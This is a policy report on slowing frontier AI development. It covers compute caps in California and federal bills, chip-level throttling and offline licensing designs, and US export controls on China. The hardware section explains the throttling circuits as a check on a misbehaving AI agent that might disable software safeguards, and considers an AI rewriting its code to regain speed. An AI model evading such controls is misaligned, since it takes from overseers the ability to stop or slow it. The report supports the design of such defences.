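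All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act is closest to SB 27 because it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, published an outline on November 19 (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

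A limit on capability growth wouldn't weaken as companies bought chips or found better methods. But the regulator would need a reliable way to measure capability. SB 27's cap is also meant to start more than a year before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would. Hashim and colleagues report that those measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if the act had passed in January 2027.

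The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalize today's AI. SB 27 avoids having to define superintelligence by limiting the computing power companies use for research, but it would allow them to build a dangerous system eventually. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason.

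As of December 9, none of these bills was law:

| Bill | Status | Main limit or effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 27, California | Introduced December 7 | Cap on the research share, waiting period and further state limits |
| AB 1, California | Introduced December 7 | State orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |
| SB 11, California | Introduced December 7 | Moratorium |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal power to block models and limit capability growth |
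| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Federal approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version published | Federal power to block models, but no binding safety standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Three-year block on state laws about AI-model development |

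Federal bills that haven't passed by January 3, when the next Congress begins, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. California's bills have a head start because lawmakers introduced them at the beginning of a two-year session. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass similar legislation.

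## Chips designed to run AI more slowly on command

California's cap on research compute would rely on companies' own reports until October 2028, but chips could enforce some limits without reports. Engineers at Princeton University have designed circuits that would make a chip run language models up to five times more slowly on command, while slowing most other programs much less. They have tested the circuits only in simulation. Congress may soon pass a chip-security bill to track exported chips, but the bill is not meant to slow them.

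*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes chip controls meant for an AI agent that misbehaves. Such an agent might disable software safeguards on the same computer, and switching off the chip would stop every other program running on it. Slowing the agent would give people time to investigate. A government could use the same circuits to slow AI development, though Ma and Forzani didn't design them for that.

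### Why AI work depends on memory

A language model has far too many weights to fit beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, so the chip keeps them in a large main memory. It moves them in small blocks, first to a cache that all its cores use and then to a "shared memory" inside each core. Each of these memories is closer to the arithmetic circuits than the one before it but holds less data.

Fetching data takes much longer than calculating with it. An Nvidia A100, a data-center chip from 2020, can do roughly 150 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from main memory. When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip does only two operations with each weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. A weight usually takes up two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte and its arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time. Companies therefore answer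 many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight it fetches for several answers.

When a model reads a user's prompt, it can process thousands of tokens together, which it can't do when writing a response. It uses each weight thousands of times, and the arithmetic circuits stay busy as long as the cache keeps supplying the same blocks of data. Engineers call the reading stage prefill and the writing stage decode. A control that slows one stage may hardly affect the other.

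### The four controls

Ma and Forzani compared ten possible controls and selected four.

Reducing the cache size leaves less room for data that the chip will soon use again. The A100's cache has 16 slots for each group of memory addresses, and the control stops the chip from putting new data into some of them. With only two slots left, the chip keeps discarding data and fetching it again from main memory.

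Cache delay makes each request wait before the cache handles it. This slows writing most, since the cores have little else to do while they wait. During reading, the cores can usually switch to other calculations.

To limit cache bandwidth, the chip lets each section of the cache send at most one reply in a set number of cycles, or ticks of the chip's clock. The circuit uses the token-bucket method, which AI companies also use to limit customers' requests.

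The last control restricts access to shared memory. A core can normally use 32 sections of this memory in the same cycle, but only four at the strictest setting, so some requests that would have run together have to wait.

The table shows how much performance falls when each resource drops to an eighth of its normal level, or when the delay becomes eight times longer. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

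| Control | Loss when reading | Loss when writing | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not reported |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

An 80% loss means a task takes five times as long. No single control slows both reading and writing that much. If a service spends half its time on each, the cache-size control alone makes the whole job take about three times as long. Slowing the whole job fivefold would also require the delay.

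Combining controls usually slows a chip less than their separate effects imply, because a chip that is already waiting for one thing loses little by waiting for another. For example, two controls that each halve performance typically leave more than a quarter of it. A smaller cache combined with slower main memory is an exception. The chip then needs main memory more often and waits longer each time, so the combined loss is larger than the separate losses imply.

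All four controls together need about 26,000 extra flip-flops, whose transistors would equal roughly a thousandth of 1% of the 54 billion in an A100. This estimate excludes some supporting logic and the circuits that would check whether a command is genuine.

The controls also work quickly. Changing the cache size takes longest, because old data stays in the closed slots until the chip replaces it, but this takes 80,000 cycles, or about 57 microseconds on an A100. The paper's figure of about 50 milliseconds is wrong. People would be much slower. In OpenAI's September incident, monitoring took up to 15 minutes just to raise an alarm.

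### How far the simulation goes

The results come from Accel-Sim, a program that imitates a chip cycle by cycle. Ma and Forzani ran the main calculations of three open models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, on a simulated A100. They then estimated the running time of whole models by adding up the times of the five longest calculations, and found similar losses.

To see how the controls affected other work, they tried each one on six sample programs for scientific computing, graphics and converting data. Most slowed far less than the language models did, but one simulation program that relies on shared memory slowed considerably when the chip restricted access to that memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. Six programs are a small sample, though, and a large scientific simulation that uses the cache heavily might slow as much as a language model.

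The study didn't simulate training, but the cache-size and bandwidth controls would probably slow it, because the model processes many tokens at once, as it does when reading a prompt. Large training runs also spend time passing data between chips, which these controls wouldn't slow directly, so the overall slowdown could be less than fivefold.

If a regulator did slow all of a company's research chips fivefold, the slowdown formula gives

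5^0.78 ≈ 3.5

so progress would be about 3.5 times slower. As with a percentage cap, the effect would wear off as the company added chips, unless the regulator kept tightening the controls.

### Who would turn the control

Ma and Forzani describe two ways to trigger a slowdown. A detector on the chip could recognize dangerous behavior and slow the chip automatically, but that would require a much better understanding of what happens inside a model. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a digitally signed command, and the chip would check the signature before slowing down. They leave open who that authority should be.

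If an AI company held the hardware control itself, the advantage would be that an AI agent with full access to the computer couldn't turn the control off. The company wouldn't be able to stop its jobs much faster than it can with software, which already lets OpenAI stop its research jobs within 35 seconds.

If a government controlled the circuits, it could slow every company at the same time. But the circuits affect language models regardless of their use, so customers would lose as much speed as researchers. To slow only research, the government would need to know which chips were being used for it, so it would still depend on compute disclosures.

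### Licenses that run out

A command to slow down has to reach the chip, and whoever runs the data center could block it. An offline license avoids this problem because the chip needs regular permission to keep working. It could operate like this:

1. The chipmaker builds in a counter and a key for recognizing genuine licenses.
2. The licensing authority signs a license for one particular chip, with a serial number and a number of operations.
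3. The chip checks the signature, rejects any license it has used before, and adds the operations to its balance.
4. The balance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another license.

The owner can deliver the license as a file, so the chip needs no internet connection. A smuggled chip would stop by itself once its balance ran out.

Suppose each chip's license allows 2 × 10²⁰ operations a month. An H100 training a model at 30% of its peak speed would use that up in just under eight days. A company with 100,000 such chips could do 2 × 10²⁵ operations a month. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would finish early in the fifth month instead of after 39 days.

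A company with 500,000 chips could complete the same run in eight days, because one month's licenses for all the chips would cover enough operations. The license therefore limits a company's total compute but not the size of a single run, and the total grows whenever the company buys more chips. To hold the total constant, the authority would have to reduce each chip's allowance.

The license would also restrict training much more than serving customers. A chip generating answers at 5% of its peak speed would use only 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations in a month and never reach the limit. This helps if the aim is to spare customers, but AI agents that help with research also spend much of their time generating text, so the license could leave them almost unaffected.

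Counting how often a chip uses its memory would measure more of the agents' work. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) discuss such measures in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* but consider them too complex and variable to trigger a pause. If the license were based on operations instead, the authority would have to decide how much of the allowance each 8-bit or 16-bit operation uses.

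### Limits on linked chips

A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. A "fixed set" design would let each chip communicate only with the others in its set. If a set were limited to 1,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost 11 years at the usual 30% of peak speed. Customers would hardly notice, because a company can serve them with many separate copies of a model, each running on a small number of chips.

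Most experiments like those in Barnett's catalog could also continue, because they needed far fewer chips than that. A limit on linked chips would therefore restrict the size of single training runs more than it would restrict research. Companies would also have a reason to invent ways of training across several sets of linked chips that exchange data slowly or rarely, so the limit might become less effective over time.

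Some of the parts for these schemes exist, but so far they serve the owner of the chip and not a regulator:

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Lowering a chip's clock speed | In use, mainly to save power |
| Dividing one chip among several users | In use on Nvidia's data-center chips |
| Metering customers' use of rented chips | In use, through cloud companies' software |
| The four memory controls | Simulated |
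| Offline licenses | Designs only, including one based on firmware |
| Off-switch inside the chip | Design only |
| Fixed sets of linked chips | Design only |

The think tank RAND described offline licenses and fixed sets in 2024. Al Ramiah and colleagues include both in their plan for a worldwide pause, along with hardware caps on FLOP, but acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use. Exporters have sold chips with permanently reduced performance, but nobody can adjust those on command.

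### Old chips and tampering

Nobody can add new circuits to a chip that a company already owns. Suppose every new chip has the controls, a company's compute grows fourfold a year, and a regulator orders a fivefold slowdown after one year. A quarter of the company's compute still comes from older, unrestricted chips, so its total falls only 2.5-fold.

The company could also move its research to the old chips. If research normally gets half the compute, research compute would then fall by a factor of only 1.7, and progress would be about 1.5 times slower instead of 3.5 times. If the slowdown came after another year of growth, research compute would fall by a factor of 3.3. Requiring the controls well before anyone needs them would therefore make a big difference.

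A license that uses firmware, the basic software built into a device, might work on some existing chips after an update. But owners would have to install the update, and they might find firmware easier to remove than a circuit.

Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip itself, even with physical access. This assumption is doubtful if the owner is a foreign government with its own chip engineers. It is more plausible if the owner is an American AI company, which would have to modify hundreds of thousands of chips without any employee or supplier reporting it. Inspectors could also check a random sample of chips for damage.

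An AI could try to regain speed by rewriting its software to suit the restricted chip. Ma and Forzani think it would gain little, because the programs they tested already adjust how they divide the work.

### Could an attacker take over the control?

A remote shutoff could let an attacker disable many computers at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that people could die if the chips ran medical or safety equipment without a backup. Companies would also keep using old chips after the manufacturer stopped fixing their flaws.

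The center's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access system the following year. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

A speed control doesn't need to reveal any data, unlike Clipper's access system, which exposed private conversations. The comparison is still relevant because experts had assured the public that Clipper was secure, and a design mistake in a speed control could remain in millions of chips for years.

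Slowing chips instead of stopping them would reduce the harm from an attack, especially if medical and industrial programs kept most of their speed. An offline license would remove the remote command. Thieves who stole the authority's signing key could issue themselves unlimited licenses, which would defeat the limit but wouldn't shut anyone down. An attack that stopped the authority from issuing licenses would be more dangerous, because chips everywhere would gradually run out of them.

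As a precaution, a chip without a valid license could slow to a fifth of its normal speed instead of stopping. In the earlier example, that would let it do about 58% more work in a month than its license allowed. A stricter license would offset the extra work.

### Chipmakers' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about this.

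That conversation was about confirming where chips are. Letting someone else slow them down is a much bigger demand, and a company could accept location checks while opposing throttling. Foreign customers might reasonably worry that the US government would use that control in a trade dispute.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that security mechanisms would use extra power, reduce performance and drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. The simulation suggests that the circuits would add very little overhead, but it can't show whether customers would trust them. Supporters of tracking hope it would increase sales instead. According to the findings in the U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025), better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

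### What Congress is considering

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Supporters mainly want to keep American chips out of China. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the government needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

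The bill then became part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the text released on December 8 would require businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three chip laws in that text. As of December 9, both chambers still had to vote on the defense bill.

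The committee's March version of the bill gave the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the mechanism could be as simple as periodic inspections, and that owners might move chips elsewhere beforehand. Rehman would make the inspections random.

The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. A bill enacted in December 2026 might therefore not lead to stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030. The Senate's original version included a study of ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work, and critics feared the study would lead to a shutoff.

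Even then, the March version would apply only to chips that go abroad or change hands there. It wouldn't give the government any power to slow the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use in American data centers.

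## US limits on chip exports and their effect on Chinese AI companies

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022, are the largest attempt so far to slow others' AI projects by limiting their compute. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones, and US compute at six to nine times China's. The restrictions probably explain part of the lag, but nobody knows how much, because Chinese companies have also obtained chips and know-how in ways the rules were meant to prevent or didn't cover.

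The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI companies also matters for limits within the US, because the most common objection to slowing American companies is that Chinese ones would catch up.

### What the rules measure

An export rule has to define an advanced chip. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

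Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations, but each counts half as much, so its TPP stays the same. California's bill doesn't adjust for the length of the numbers.

The 2022 rule also covered link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed an export license only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its link speed was at least 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could avoid the license requirement by lowering either one. It made the H800, which was nearly the same as the H100 but had slower links.

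In October 2023 the government closed this gap. It dropped link speed from the definition and required a license for any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also added a limit based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without that limit, a company could have divided one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP threshold.

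Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2, two of the thresholds at which weaker chips became subject to the rules.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| Performance density | 19 | 19 | 2.9 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
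| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Sales to China without a license | Ended in 2022 | Ended in 2023 | Ended in April 2025 |

The H20 does arithmetic 6.7 times more slowly than the H100, which is a serious handicap in training. But its memory is faster, so it can sometimes generate text faster than an H100. That advantage became more valuable as companies used more reinforcement learning and AI agents, which both generate a lot of text.

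### The rules up to December 2026

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In January 2026, the administration opened the way for sales of much faster chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews case by case any application to sell China a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It previously refused nearly all such applications. Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 and has faster memory, falls within the new limits.

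A seller's shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, so a million H200s shipped in the US would allow up to 500,000 for China. The sales must not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the US has to test samples from each shipment. The easier treatment covers only exports from the US, and the agency still expects to refuse applications to send the same chips to China from a third country.

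By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US allowed it, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without importing them. A new rule restricts this from November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using rented compute to get around the limits on shipments.

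According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Those already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

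The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Some American-owned customers are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that the Trump administration never enforced.

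The export limits still have gaps. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) pointed out in December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers inside the US and use them from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended a separate rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four bills meant to close gaps, including the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act.

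### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024. In its technical report, the company said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs for 2.788 million GPU-hours, which works out to about 57 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that cost $5.6 million. Many news stories treated this as the cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek had stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

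The run used roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times as much.

The H800's slow links were a particular problem for V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. The weights it uses belong to small sub-networks called experts, which are spread over many chips, so every token's data has to travel to the right experts and back. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculations, so chips that waited for the data would have sat idle about half the time.

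DeepSeek's engineers reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. They also divided the work into batches, so a chip could process one batch while the data for another was in transit. On each chip, they set aside 20 of the 132 cores to manage the traffic. They did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much space as 16-bit ones.

Those 20 cores are about 15% of the chip, and some of them would have been handling data traffic even on H100s. The 2022 rule therefore seems to have required a lot of extra engineering from DeepSeek but reduced its computing speed only modestly. The 2023 rule was much stricter. If DeepSeek had used the same number of H20s at the same fraction of their peak speed, the run would have taken more than a year.

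### What DeepSeek said about its shortage

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, half because of weaker methods and half because of weaker data.

DeepSeek's results were still close to the frontier. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and that roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model had less world knowledge than leading American models because it was trained with less compute. In its April 2026 report on V4, the company estimated that the model was about three to six months behind the frontier. The US government's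 Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated V4 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

People on both sides of the export debate cite DeepSeek. Critics of the controls argue that scarcity pushed the company to become more efficient. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, replies that efficient models like R1 don't make compute less important, because a country with more chips can apply the same methods at larger scale, run more experiments and serve more users. Both arguments can be true, because DeepSeek's methods got more out of each chip and the company published them, so American companies could use them too.

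### Why the evidence is hard to read

DeepSeek's V3 model is weak evidence about the effect of the current rules because it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the first rule took effect. A stockpile like this delays the effect of a ban, and the delay is longest for companies that see the ban coming. But as AI companies need more chips each year, an old stockpile meets a smaller share of that need.

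Smuggling makes it hard to know how many chips Chinese companies have. Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025.

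Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records only its next stop, so a server shipped through Malaysia appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, a price typical of AI servers.

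Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips. Most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must therefore be based on trade in earlier years, other routes or the firm's private data, which outsiders can't check.

Counts of the chips inside China also leave out rented compute. In late November, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian firms, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries have needed licenses to buy advanced chips since 2023, a requirement the government restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Renting chips in someone else's data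 center did not require a license until November.

The new rental limit is strict for frontier training but would still allow a lot of research. With 760 H100s, a company could repeat V3's training in about five months, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 13 years. Most experiments in Barnett's catalog of past innovations needed fewer than 100 H100s.

Chinese companies also save compute by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, lists smuggled chips, rented chips and American models' outputs as the three main ways the US has helped Chinese AI, and reports that the US government and AI companies moved to block all three in November.

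Even with perfect figures, the effect of export controls would be hard to isolate, because there is no China without them to use as a comparison. Chinese AI companies also have less revenue than American ones, so they would probably have fewer chips even without the controls.

One can at least estimate the most that a shortage of chips could explain. Parrack estimates that a leading American AI company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If both companies' compute grows fourfold a year, the Chinese company has as much as the American one had

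ln(3.5) ÷ ln(4) = 0.9 years

or about 11 months earlier. If it was equally good at everything else, it should be at most about 11 months behind. Most estimates of the actual lag are somewhat shorter, which is what one would expect if copying and published research made up for part of the shortage. This calculation gives the export controls too much credit if Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips anyway, and too little if Chinese compute is growing more slowly than American compute.

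### Do the controls backfire?

Some opponents argue that the controls will speed up the development of China's own chip industry. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among others, who would rather keep China dependent on American chips. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling those chips.

Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that some accounts exaggerate how quickly China is replacing American AI chips and how good the replacements are. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), however, predicts that export controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI if the US relies on them alone, partly because of smuggling.

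Rhodium Group modeled how policy and Chinese chip production would affect the compute gap. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the US stops smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws permission to sell H200s. The table shows how many times more compute the US would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

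| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in both columns, and they make the most difference if Chinese factories struggle. The model doesn't show whether strict controls would make those factories grow faster. If they did, the realistic choice might be between the bottom right and top left of the table, which have the same gap. The effect is clearer in the shorter term, because new chip factories take years to build. Strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times.

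Rhodium Group considers a muddle between the two policies most likely.

### Current estimates of the gap

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the US led China in AI capability by four to eight months. In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the lead was six to nine months and that the US had about seven times as much compute. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to nine months as the US tightened its rules.

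These estimates are less precise than they look. They mostly cover models that outsiders can test, but the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released. Distillation can also make a model do better on familiar tests than in unfamiliar work. Both factors would make the true gap larger than it appears in public comparisons.

The compute estimates differ partly in what they count. Parrack gives the US a 9 to 1 advantage, while Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the US with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. A national total is also a poor guide to any single company's compute, and Parrack estimates a ratio of only 3.5 to 1 between leading companies.

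### Would China catch up if the US slowed down?

In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that falling behind China is a greater danger than AI itself. He contrasts AI with the nuclear arms race, in which the US could have caught up by building more missiles if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. Catching up in AI is harder, he contends, because better AI helps build better AI. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who warns that a country that loses its lead in AI might never recover it.

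If Brose is right, slightly misjudging the size of the lead could have permanent consequences. The argument is strongest if AI is close to improving itself without much human help. If progress stays gradual, a country that fell a few months behind could probably recover, just as Chinese companies have so far stayed close while trailing.

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought in October, accepts the safety case for pacing AI development and asks whether the US can do it without losing its lead over China. He thinks it can, because its real advantage is compute, rather than its few months' lead in research. A ninefold advantage in compute equals about 19 months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year, and more than three years if it doubles each year.

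He estimates that an American company with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times faster than a Chinese one at the same capability. The slowdown formula used for compute caps gives about 2.6 times. Either way, the American company could match its rival's speed with a fraction of its chips, or keep pulling ahead with somewhat more. It could use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

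The US could also use far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. Suppose the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and China uses half of its unit for research. If one American project used the same amount for research, the US would have 8.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the military and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each used that amount, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

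Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might prevent setbacks like OpenAI's pauses and its canceled release, and so slow development little overall. That seems optimistic for a strict limit, because those setbacks caused delays of weeks or months, while supporters of a cap hope for a delay of a year or more. Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if China can steal it. American companies are not on track to protect their models from a foreign government, and pacing would give them time to improve their security.

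### How strict a limit could the US afford?

The 9 to 1 argument depends on how much research the limit still allows. If an American company has 3.5 units of compute and a Chinese rival has 1 unit and uses half of it for research, the American company needs 14% of its compute to match the rival's research and 29% to do twice as much.

A 15% cap on research would therefore eliminate nearly all of the American company's advantage in research compute. Under a 5% cap, the Chinese company would have almost three times as much research compute and would progress about 2.3 times faster at the same level of capability. Parrack's figures support a moderate cap much better than a severe one, at least for a long slowdown by the US alone.

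China could also combine its companies' chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that each country's total compute matters less than whether China can give one company enough to match the American frontier, just as a country can deter a rival that has more nuclear weapons. If China pooled the chips of two companies like the one above, their joint project would have almost twice the research compute of an American company under a 15% cap. Parrack lists pooling as the first objection to his argument. The US could respond by letting its own companies cooperate, though competition law might hinder this.

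CSIS based its argument on training runs with around 100,000 chips. It expected frontier runs to need millions by 2030 if the trend continued, which would make it harder for China to concentrate enough chips in one place.

### How long would catching up take?

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. That is longer than the American lead of four to eight months because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. Chinese companies would soon run out of better American models and new methods to copy.

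A rough calculation extends this to a slowdown. If China needs 12 months to cover a six-month lead by itself, it advances at half the normal American speed. Let L be the lead in months at normal American speed, c China's speed as a fraction of it, and N how many times slower the US goes. Then

months until China catches up = L ÷ (c − 1/N)

If the US slows to a third of its normal speed, China needs 36 months to catch up. If the US slows only to half speed, the two countries advance at the same speed and China never catches up. These results are sensitive to the size of the US lead. If the lead is eight months instead of six, the same one-year estimate implies a faster pace for China, and a threefold US slowdown would let it catch up in 24 months. If the lead is four months, China would never catch up under the same slowdown.

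These times are probably too long. The formula assumes China's speed stays constant, although its compute is growing and its AI will help more with research. Chinese companies could also keep copying American models, which would still be improving slowly. The AI Futures Project itself expects the US could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone. The US would watch China's progress and speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

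That plan requires the US to know how far ahead it is, including how good China's unreleased models are. It also requires a government to lift a limit quickly when AI may be most dangerous. But companies under a cap on research would still have their chips, so they could return to full speed sooner than if they had to buy new ones.

The group adds that racing may not protect the lead either. If China can steal American models, it could get superhuman AI soon after the US does, however fast the US goes. Slowing research while improving security could leave the US with a larger lead when it matters most. This depends on companies using the time to improve their security, which a cap alone wouldn't make them do.

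China might also choose to slow down, since its leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. An article in Lawfare rejects both the idea that the US can't regulate AI because China won't and the belief that the US can stay ahead by denying technology to its rivals, so its support for regulation doesn't depend on export controls.

Most of the argument that US companies can slow down without falling behind depends on export limits. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls as believing that the US can slow its own companies only if it also slows China's. In Rhodium's least favorable scenario, the US compute advantage over China would fall from 9:1 to 3:1. If the gap between leading companies shrank in proportion, an American company would have only about 1.2 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, and would have to use more than 40% of it for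 research to keep up with a rival that used half of its own.

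## A worldwide ceiling on the size of training runs

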